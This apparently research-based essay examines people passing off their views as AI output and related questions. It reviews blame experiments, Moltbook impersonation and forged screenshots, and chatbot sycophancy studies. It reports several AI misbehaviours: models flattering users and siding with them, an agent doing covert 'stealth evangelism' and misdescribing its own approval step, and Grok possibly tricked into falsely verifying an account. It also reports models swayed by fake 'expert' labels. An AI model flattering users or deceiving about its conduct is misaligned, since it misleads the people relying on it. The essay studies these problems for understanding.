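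Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with 149 people in Germany. Participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's payment. For some, the delegate was another participant, and for the others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do in each case.

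After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to the algorithm received an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had relied on their own work. Delegating to a human made almost no difference (€0.83, compared with €0.73 without delegating). After a good outcome, delegating to the algorithm didn't reduce people's reward, so in this experiment they avoided some blame without giving up credit. The advantage was small and barely statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues did not report testing whether it was larger than the advantage of delegating to a human. Participants also didn't exploit it. 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

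Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite in four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants considered a two-member bank team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but it was unclear which member was responsible. They assigned a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for the effect.

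Autonomy may explain part of the disagreement. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user (78 compared with 45), presumably because the AI had chosen the harmful method. Speakers would therefore probably be blamed less for a conclusion if they claimed an AI had reached it alone than if they admitted working on it with one, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the AI's independence.

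When people blame an AI, they may later shift some of that blame to others, including its user. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 48 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some of its share to the user. They gave the user more than a proportional share of the AI's fault, based on the fault they had already assigned to each party, in only 16 judgements.

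People who want to avoid blame may also doubt that a machine can take it. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked experienced managers to forecast sales after receiving advice. The managers preferred to share responsibility with human advisers, unless they perceived the AI as socially competent. A chatbot that can explain and apologise may seem more able to take the blame than the forecasting program in that experiment.

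None of these researchers studied blame for an opinion. Someone who pastes a chatbot's offensive remark into a discussion has still chosen to paste it, so *B* is probably small unless the AI appears to have published the remark on its own.

### How the practice weakens itself

Suppose that genuine AI answers are right 90% of the time and human answers 60% of the time, and that a share *f* of the claims people credit to AI really come from humans. The accuracy of a claim with an AI label is then:

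0.9(1 − *f*) + 0.6*f* = 0.9 − 0.3*f*

If half the AI labels are false (*f* = 0.5), AI-labelled claims are right 75% of the time. That figure is lower if people pass off mostly their weakest claims as AI output. If those claims are right only 30% of the time, AI-labelled claims at the same *f* are right 60% of the time, no more often than openly human claims.

Readers who know this will trust the label less, which reduces the reward for using it falsely. In the earlier payoff example, suppose the label's credibility advantage falls from 10 to 10(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of labels that are false. With a 10% chance of exposure, the speaker's net gain is then 3 − 10*f*, which reaches zero when 30% of labels are false. Claims with the label are still right 81% of the time at that point, so the practice can stop growing well before it makes the label worthless. It also hurts honest people,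 because readers discount their genuine AI answers too.

This depends on readers knowing *f*. A reader who assumes that every AI label is genuine will expect 90% accuracy even when half are false, so each new liar can exploit that reader as easily as the first. Readers also need to know the local rate, not just the average. If 30% of labels are false overall but 80% are false in one forum, a reader there who assumes the average will expect 81% accuracy and get 66%. Readers may not learn from experience, because opinions seldom bring the feedback that participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues needed before they relied less on a bad assistant.

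Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. "An AI told me this" is usually cheap talk. In the standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, the listener knows how the speaker's interests differ from their own and interprets the message accordingly. The more their interests differ, the less information the message can carry, and beyond a certain point the listener ignores it. A programmer can believe a colleague who credits a bug fix to Claude, because both want the program to work. In a political argument, a speaker wants to be believed whether or not the opinion came from an AI, so a listener who understood this would give the attribution little weight.

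In Crawford and Sobel's model, listeners cannot be fooled on average because they know the speaker's incentives and correctly account for them. Real readers may not know that anyone has a reason to fake an AI label, and a writer who fakes one exploits those who don't. Checks on where a text came from would help by raising *d*. They would also make the label verifiable, so it would be more than cheap talk.

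### The opposite incentive

Many people today do the reverse and present an AI's work as their own. In a survey of 2,037 working Americans for the software company WalkMe, 32.5% admitted to this in 2026, down from 48.7% a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* puts the share of employees who have hidden AI use and presented its output as their own at over half. Most adults say that others should not hide AI use in their work, though nearly half would do it themselves, according to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates could be higher, and the fall in the WalkMe figures could mean either that fewer people do this or that fewer admit it.

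The practice resembles ghostwriting, in which one person writes under another's name, usually for money. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?*, traces the word to a 1908 newspaper story about a society woman's book. Clients keep the credit but sometimes blame the ghostwriter, as Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, did over a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met Kim Jong Un.

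Disclosing AI use can provoke a backlash. After a shooting at Michigan State University in 2023, Vanderbilt University sent its students a message about taking care of each other, with a note in tiny type that it was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Anderson recounts that students objected, the university apologised and an ethics investigation followed.

Workers expect similar reactions. Respondents quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) feared that others would think they had done no work at all. Those open to disclosure preferred to explain how they had used AI rather than apply a simple label. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) cites evidence that writers acknowledge an AI's contribution less often than a human collaborator's. People conceal AI use more often when the stakes are high or the work reflects on them, according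 to research summarised in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026).

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave up money to punish peers who had used language models, and punished heavier use more. They punished people who only reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could observe. Participants apparently discounted these reports, which are easy to make and hard to verify.

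The payoff condition covers this case with the signs reversed. Someone who has an AI-written text gains by claiming to have written it if *V*(*a*<sub>H</sub> − *a*<sub>AI</sub>) + *C* − *B* exceeds the expected loss from exposure. The earlier numbers give −7, so hiding the AI's role would not be worthwhile. If the credit at stake rises from 8 to 40, as it might for a student's essay, the gain is 25 before subtracting the expected loss from exposure. For the same text and audience, at most one of the two deceptions can be worthwhile, because their gains before exposure are equal and opposite.

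People therefore tend to benefit from hiding AI use when the audience is judging the person, as in job applications, coursework, apologies and art. They tend to benefit from presenting their own views as an AI's when the audience is judging the claim, distrusts the speaker and would give the speaker little credit anyway. They also benefit where AI authorship is the attraction, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The same person might hide a chatbot's help with a cover letter and attribute their own views on rent control to the chatbot.

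Workplace norms can remove the reason to hide AI use. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly varied whether the author was described as junior or senior and whether a note said the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated the same code lower when it was attributed to a junior colleague. Almost 98% of the participants generated code with AI themselves. Butler and colleagues also describe an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but only reviewers who had not adopted AI gave lower ratings.

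Some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the note, which would have hidden an effect. If the result is right, though, disclosing AI use there brings neither a penalty nor a reward, so engineers would gain nothing by hiding it or falsely claiming it.

### When the reader is a language model

Chatbots read web pages before answering, and companies use models to screen documents, so a speaker may need to convince a model instead of a person. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapts experiments on human algorithm aversion to test whether models trust algorithms or human experts more. The main tests, run in mid-2024, covered eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

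1. Each model rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, from predicting the weather to recommending a gift. On average, every model gave the human a higher rating, by between 5 and 31 points on a 100-point scale.
2. For six tasks, each model saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the true outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then bet $100 on which would get the next case right.

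Most of the models favoured the algorithm in their bets, even though they had stated more trust in the human. When the human had the better record, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm an estimated 68% of the time. The larger models made this mistake much less often.

When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pattern had changed. Average trust ratings were close to neutral, and only GPT-5 showed a significant gap, in favour of the algorithm. But all six rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. They mostly bet on the better predictor, and their remaining tilt towards algorithms was not quite statistically significant. A label chosen to suit the 2024 models could therefore have been the wrong choice for the newer ones.

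"Algorithm" is a broad term, and the 2024 models' stated trust was lower for an "LLM agent" than for a plain algorithm. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) directly compared humans and other language models as sources. They gave four models yes-or-no questions, along with answers supposedly from human experts, friends or other language models. In one experiment up to nine sources all agreed, and in another a human and a language model disagreed.

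| Type of question | Agreed with nine wrong experts | Agreed with nine wrong language models | Changed answers that moved towards an expert, not a language model | Changed answers that moved towards a friend, not a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% | 91% | 40% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 39% | 81% | 28% |

The models would have given some of these wrong answers without any advice, but the advice attributed to experts and to language models differed only in its label. When a friend and a language model disagreed, the models that changed their answers usually sided with the language model. A person without credentials might therefore gain by passing off a view as an AI's, but would gain more by inventing an expert. Other false labels may work too. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language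 Models*, found that most of the models they tested accepted wrong answers far more often from a "verified source" than from the user.

Models are not always more easily swayed than people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than language models' judgements.

More recent models can also rate a text lower because an AI produced it. In October and November 2026, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, changing only each paper's statement of how AI was used (*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026). Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Three of the six reviewers gave lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. When told that an AI had done all the work, all six lowered their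 ratings, by 0.2 to 4.1 points on a ten-point scale.

In a simulation where one AI reviewer decided which papers to accept, those three reviewers rejected more of the previously accepted papers when the papers disclosed the use of an agent. The share rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than it would have been from a repeat review alone. Authors facing such a reviewer have a reason to understate the AI's role. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could still require the disclosure but withhold it from the AI reviewer.

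## Have people already passed off human writing as AI output?

People presented human work as a machine's long before chatbots existed. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Habsburg court in Vienna a life-sized figure in Turkish dress that seemed to play chess by clockwork. A strong player hidden in the cabinet below moved its arm. The Turk, as people called it, toured Europe and later America. It made Kempelen famous, and a later owner, Johann Maelzel, sold tickets to see it. The hidden players got no credit, but their games drew crowds that few chess players could have drawn under their own names.

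In 1984 a publisher promoted *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* as the first book written by a computer. The stated author was Racter, a program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter that assembled sentences from templates. Critics later argued that humans had written far more of the text than the cover suggested, through elaborate templates and editing, and the exact share is still disputed. Chamberlain and Etter gained publicity for the book and the program, which also went on sale.

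Horse_ebooks was a Twitter account that posted odd fragments of text, and its many followers took it for a malfunctioning advertising bot. It had begun as one, but in 2013 Susan Orlean revealed in *The New Yorker* that an artist, Jacob Bakkila, had been posting by hand for about two years. The account gave Bakkila an audience for a performance, and the announcement also promoted a new interactive video project.

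Companies have also passed off human labour as AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that Saniger had raised over $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines made them by hand.

In all four cases, audiences or investors valued the human work more because a machine had supposedly done it. None of the people responsible was trying to win support for an opinion.

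### A social network for AI agents

The largest recent case is Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while humans watched. These agents are programs that give a language model a schedule, a memory and tools such as web access. Many ran on OpenClaw, a free framework that people install on their own computers.

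Within days, posts on the site debated machine consciousness, promoted a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also amazed at first, but later called the site a "dumpster fire".

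People could influence what appeared under an agent's name in several ways, but much of the excitement about these posts depended on the belief that the agents had come up with them on their own.

1. **They could write the post.** The security company Wiz explains in Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* that a human could send text to the site with a simple web request, and it would appear as an agent's post. Moltbook had no means of checking that an "agent" was an AI.
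2. **They could take over someone else's agent.** Moltbook had left its database open to anyone who found a key in the website's code. Wiz could have impersonated any agent, and edited a live post to prove that outsiders could change what agents had supposedly written.
3. **They could tell their own agent what to post.** Some owners might dictate a view, and others only suggest a subject.
4. **They could write the agent's standing instructions.** The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, describes files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting.

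Moltbook's instructions also suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day. By mid-February, agents had to pass a test before posting, but, according to 10a Labs, a person could solve it by hand or have a model solve it.

Anyone who wrote or dictated an opinion that appeared as an agent's was clearly passing off a human view as AI output. It is harder to classify an agent that someone gave a personality and then left alone. *MIT Technology Review*, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), described even posts that bots wrote as "more puppetry than autonomy", but an agent's owner, unlike a puppeteer, may not know what it will do next. 10a Labs points out that agents keep responding to one another, which can produce results that no single human controls.

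Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts owned the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised, or roughly 88 agents each. This shows how easily people could inflate the site's membership, but not who wrote the posts, because one person can run many agents that generate their own text. Many of the registered agents may never have posted. According to Huamani, Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own agent to register a million users. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) covers posts and comments from only 55,932 accounts, although its data span just two weeks and lack most of the comments.

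### Looking for humans in the timing of posts

Li tried to separate human influence from automatic activity by studying when accounts posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, and Moltbook instructed agents to leave at least four hours between visits. An agent that runs without human prompting should therefore post fairly regularly. If its owner also prompts it at irregular times, the gaps between its posts should vary more.

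1. Collect the site's public posts with their times. Li gathered 226,938.
2. Leave out comments, because an agent can respond to a mention immediately, whatever its schedule.
3. For each account with at least five posts, measure the gaps between consecutive posts, and discard gaps shorter than a second as duplicates.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result, called the coefficient of variation, shows how uneven the gaps are relative to their average length.
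5. Treat a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Accounts in between remain ambiguous.

For example, two accounts might each post five times in 16 hours:

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a schedule | 4, 4, 3, 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Posts in bursts | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.78 | 1.44 |

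The average gap is the same, but the first account would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

Li could classify only 9,838 accounts, less than a fifth of the collection, because the rest had too few posts. Of those 9,838, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were ambiguous. The accounts that looked human-influenced were therefore a little under 10% of the whole collection, and the timing of posts from most of the other accounts is unknown.

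Li then looked for the origins of six themes that had spread widely or attracted press coverage. For each, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest post or comment and checked the timing of the account behind it. The table also shows how much less common each theme became after a shutdown of the site in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in frequency after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
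|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Stories about "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

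None of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence that human-influenced accounts were more likely than others to start one. Only four of the first accounts could be classified, and clearly autonomous accounts were uncommon overall. If those four had been drawn at random from all the classifiable accounts, the chance that none looked autonomous would be 0.847<sup>4</sup>, or about 51%.

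The fall in frequency is also ambiguous. Li treats it as a sign that a theme needed continued human effort, but stories about "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, fell more steeply than three of the four themes judged to be human.

Some of the origins are also uncertain. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in fields such as quantum computing and neuroscience. Language models routinely produce text like this, but Li considered the post too sophisticated for an untrained system and consistent with careful human writing.

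The post seems to be by an agent called Dominus, whose activity Lewis (2026) examined in *Autoreflection*. On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Nobody can type that fast, so software was submitting at least some of its text. A person could still have chosen the subject of the earlier post.

The origin of Crustafarianism is also disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post from the site's first days, quotes the owner of the agent that founded the religion as saying that it happened "while I slept". The owner had an obvious interest in telling that story, and the blogger suspected that humans had at least helped to keep the religion going. The account's irregular timing supports that suspicion but does not establish who wrote the founding post.

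### The shutdown as a check on the method

Li used the security breach to test the classification, because nobody had a list of posts known to be human or automatic. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and restarted on 3 February, after cancelling the credentials that agents used to log in. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that people who were actively prompting their agents would notice and return first, while owners who had left their agents running might take longer.

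The early returns fitted this prediction. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in the main results, and Li does not explain the difference.)

The paper also reports that 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. Li attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did, because they needed no manual reconnection. This contradicts the reasoning behind the first result. Both patterns could be real if keen owners returned within hours and scheduled agents followed over the next few days, but then Li's explanation for the rise must be wrong.

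The paper also gives inconsistent dates for the start of the shutdown, 31 January and 1 February, and only the later date fits a length of 44 hours. Lewis quotes an agent's post from 2 February, which suggests that the site may not have been completely silent even then. Li acknowledges producing the study in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

The shutdown may have distorted the classification it was meant to check. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of 0. If it posts this way for five days but also has one 44-hour gap, the coefficient rises to 1.34, which counts as human-influenced. With the same gap, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for the full two weeks would still have a coefficient just above 1. Li describes removing very short gaps but mentions no adjustment for the shutdown. If the 44-hour gap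 stayed in, the method would have misclassified many scheduled agents that were active before and after the shutdown.

This cannot explain all the irregularity, because few accounts looked autonomous before the shutdown either. It could help explain why only 15.3% looked autonomous over the whole period, compared with 39.3% between 7 and 10 February.

### Irregular timing without a human author

Even without a shutdown, automatic agents can post irregularly. Lewis says this can happen when another account mentions the agent, the site limits its requests, its owner's laptop shuts down, or the owner runs out of credit with the company that supplies the model. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers set their own agents to wake every 20 minutes. When sessions ran into server limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different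 frequency, but this gave them no say in what the agents wrote.

Agents can also wake and decide not to post. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, regardless of what it did before. In the long run, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will be √(1 − *p*). If it posts half the time, the coefficient is about 0.71, which is in the ambiguous range. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous, so the test misses more selective agents.

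Regular timing does not rule out human influence either. An owner can instruct an agent to praise a product or preach a religion, then let it run on schedule for weeks. A person could also prompt an agent at fixed times. Four accounts produced nearly a third of the comments Li collected in the study's first phase, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, much too fast for someone posting by hand. Li concludes that one person was probably running all four with a script, although the comments varied more than one might expect from a single operator.

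If timing and content both revealed human influence, they should roughly agree. Li searched posts for promotional language, signs that the agent was completing an assigned task and exaggerated references to being an AI. Neither these features nor the characteristics of the owners' X accounts were significantly related to timing. Li suggests that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement. For instance, an owner might schedule advertisements but prompt philosophical posts by hand. One or both signals may also be weak measures of human involvement.

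A later study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), used a looser test and found regular activity in far more accounts. It combined nearly five months of Moltbook data and kept accounts that were at least 15 days old, had posted or commented at least ten times and had no more than one gap of over a week. Of these 38,199 accounts, 30,076 (79%) passed the test.

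That test reduces the influence of a few unusually long gaps, so it avoids the problem with the shutdown. But it is lenient. If the researchers used natural logarithms, an account whose typical gap was four hours could pass even if almost half of its gaps were shorter than 1.5 hours or longer than 11. The filters also removed many accounts that people had tried once and abandoned. The difference between 79% and 15.3% is therefore weak evidence about whether Moltbook became more autonomous, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on the method.

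Neither test can establish who wrote a particular post. Lai and colleagues note that Moltbook did not record whether owners had drafted or edited their agents' posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), based on more than two million posts, also could not distinguish autonomous agents from those that humans directed or operated. There is good evidence that people could pose as agents and that some did, but no reliable estimate of how much of Moltbook they wrote.

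Asking agents how humans shaped their posts does not solve the problem, because their answers may be wrong. Lai and colleagues had some owners ask their agents about this. One agent replied that it needed its owner's approval to post replies, but the owner said that no such approval step existed and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

### Fabricated screenshots

Most people encountered Moltbook through screenshots on other sites, which created another opportunity for deception. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, investigated several of the most widely shared screenshots, which were among those behind the headlines about conscious machines. Li recounts that Stewart traced some to human marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that did not exist on the site.

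Stewart could investigate because Moltbook was public, but a missing post does not prove forgery. Lai and colleagues' data include more than 280,000 posts and comments that survived in only one archive, which had saved some items before they were deleted. A forger could claim that the original post had also disappeared.

Someone also set up a fake agent under the name of a well-known chatbot. Astral Codex Ten describes a Moltbook account called "Grok" that posted a tender message about Musk. The account appeared genuine because the real Grok account on X had verified it. A person later admitted to setting it up with an "exploit". The blog's author guessed that this person might simply have asked Grok on X to repeat the words Moltbook required for verification, in which case Grok would have falsely confirmed that it owned the account.

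There is no established estimate of how often people forge screenshots of ordinary chatbot answers in political disputes. Such forgeries are easy to make, since standard browser tools let anyone change the words on a page before taking a screenshot. The Moltbook forgeries are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because they were mostly sensational statements about machines, not verdicts on a candidate or a policy.

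Forgeries of this kind are also harder to expose. A private conversation leaves no public record to search, and a model's failure to repeat an answer proves little, because its answers vary. Fact-checkers would therefore confirm few cases even if there were many forgeries. But people have little need to forge an answer if they can steer a real chatbot into producing it.

### Attention, money or authority?

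Money explains some of the most conspicuous behaviour on Moltbook. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents then on the site, according to Astral Codex Ten. A cryptocurrency named after it was soon reportedly worth $4.35 million, though the blog's author doubted the figure. When the site reopened after the shutdown, the share of promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0%. Li infers that people with something to sell were the quickest to reconnect their agents. 10a Labs also documented two spam campaigns, which at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in one minute.

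Other owners were mainly curious. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 of them and surveyed 53. All the interviewees described wanting to explore or experiment. Survey respondents could choose up to two reasons for keeping an agent on Moltbook; 28 chose experimenting, learning or research, and 22 chose taking part in a community. About half had given their agent material of their own, which shows influence but not necessarily deception. The researchers had selected agents with distinctive output and owners they could contact. Someone who had secretly written an agent's posts would have had little reason to take part, so these answers probably understate deceptive motives.

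Many of the viral posts were interesting only if a machine had written them. "I think I may be conscious" can make international news when an AI agent writes it, but is obvious when a person does. Attributing such posts to AI therefore did more than add authority to a view that a human might have defended openly. Someone could have used the posts to support an opinion about AI, such as that it is already sentient or dangerous, but there is no direct evidence that this was the aim.

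The closest examples of people seeking authority for an opinion also involve selling something. One of the most prominent agents, eudaemon_0, argued that agents needed encrypted messages that humans could not read. Astral Codex Ten reports that the agent's human user had created the messaging app it preferred. Readers who thought the demand came from the agents themselves would have found it more striking than an advertisement from the developer. But nothing shows that the developer wrote the posts or planned that effect. Lewis found that two of the agent's comments, each over 700 characters long, were posted less than a thousandth of a second apart, so software must have submitted them. The agent may simply have been promoting the project it worked on.

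Another owner interviewed by Lai and colleagues used an agent to promote his business. The agent described its task as "stealth evangelism", which meant posting philosophical remarks about how agents cannot act in the physical world and mentioning the owner's product only when another agent asked for a solution. If this account is accurate, the owner was using apparently independent opinions to create demand. The intended audience was other agents, though, and an agent's description of its instructions may be wrong, as the reply about approval shows. A third owner gave his agent a theory of human motivation from his professional work, and the agent used it to interpret other agents' posts. The agent openly described the theory as its owner's field, so there was little deception.

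There is therefore little evidence that people falsely credit an AI to give their opinions more authority. The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Bakkila chose to reveal the truth about Horse_ebooks, and investors' losses gave prosecutors a reason to investigate Nate. Someone who has passed off a political opinion as a chatbot's has little reason to confess, and the people it persuaded may never find out.

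## Can a reader tell whose view a chatbot is voicing?

A genuine chatbot answer can express the view of the user who steered the model, perhaps unintentionally, or of the company that set its instructions. A reader who has ruled out forgery therefore still doesn't know whose opinion they are reading.

### How a user's opinion comes back as a verdict

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually describe it from their own side, and a sycophantic model tends to support that account, often in the tone of an outside adviser. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It did not tell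 the user they were right, and the article suggests that this neutral, academic style is one reason people may not notice the flattery. The user could show the reply to the girlfriend as an impartial assessment, although it rests entirely on the user's account.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

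Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat their actions as justified and the other as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. According to Stanford University, participants nevertheless found the two versions equally objective. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that some participants described the approving version as "fair" or "free from bias".

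In another experiment, 801 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply attributed to either an AI or a human. They trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it, but flattery affected their judgement about equally under both labels. Under either label, flattery had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. The researchers did not randomly assign who saw the adviser as objective, so some participants may have called it objective because it had convinced them they were right.

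People seem to judge neutrality partly by whether they like the answer. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and chatbots that challenged their beliefs highly biased. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave a chatbot with an "objective" persona an average trust rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the default version. A user can therefore sincerely cite a chatbot as a neutral judge when it agreed with them because of how they described the case.

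Sycophancy can mislead people without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes it as showing people a biased selection of evidence. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. If someone guesses that each number must be two more than the last, a chatbot can offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the true rule and the wrong guess. The user becomes more confident in the guess, even though the example doesn't show which rule is right.

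In this experiment, an unmodified chatbot behaved much like one instructed to supply confirming examples. Participants who instead saw random examples of the true rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot. A chatbot could similarly mislead a user in an argument about rent control by listing only the facts that favour the user's side.

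Warning people about a chatbot's sycophancy lowers their opinion of it more clearly than it protects them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" made people trust it slightly less and find it slightly less objective. Adding that this could harm relationships and well-being produced similar results.

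Neither warning about sycophancy significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The estimates are consistent with a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. DiGiuseppe and Robison, by contrast, found that telling people ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28% less persuasive. People may find it easier to discount a bias against them than one in their favour.

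### Does flattering advice change decisions?

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of people's behaviour with one that condemned it. They had no group that thought about the conflict without an AI, so the critical chatbot could have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group in an experiment with about 1,500 American adults and 10,000 conversations.

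1. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much of $3 to give a stranger or what a company would earn.
2. For each decision, participants stated which way they were leaning.
3. The researchers then assigned them at random to decide without a chatbot, to talk to a standard one, or to talk to one with instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted up to four minutes.
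4. Participants made their final decision, in most tasks with real money at stake.

If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the decisions of people with opposite leanings should move apart. The table shows the average gap between these decisions, in standard deviations of the decisions people made without a chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
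|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The standard chatbot favoured the user's side, but talking to it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about where it was without any conversation, so the extra flattery pulled people back towards their first inclination enough to cancel the standard version's moderating effect.

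Conlon and Schwardmann think even a sycophantic chatbot supplied facts and counterarguments that people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants could also have discounted its praise, as an employer discounts a glowing reference. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result, because the effect depended on what the chatbot wrote.

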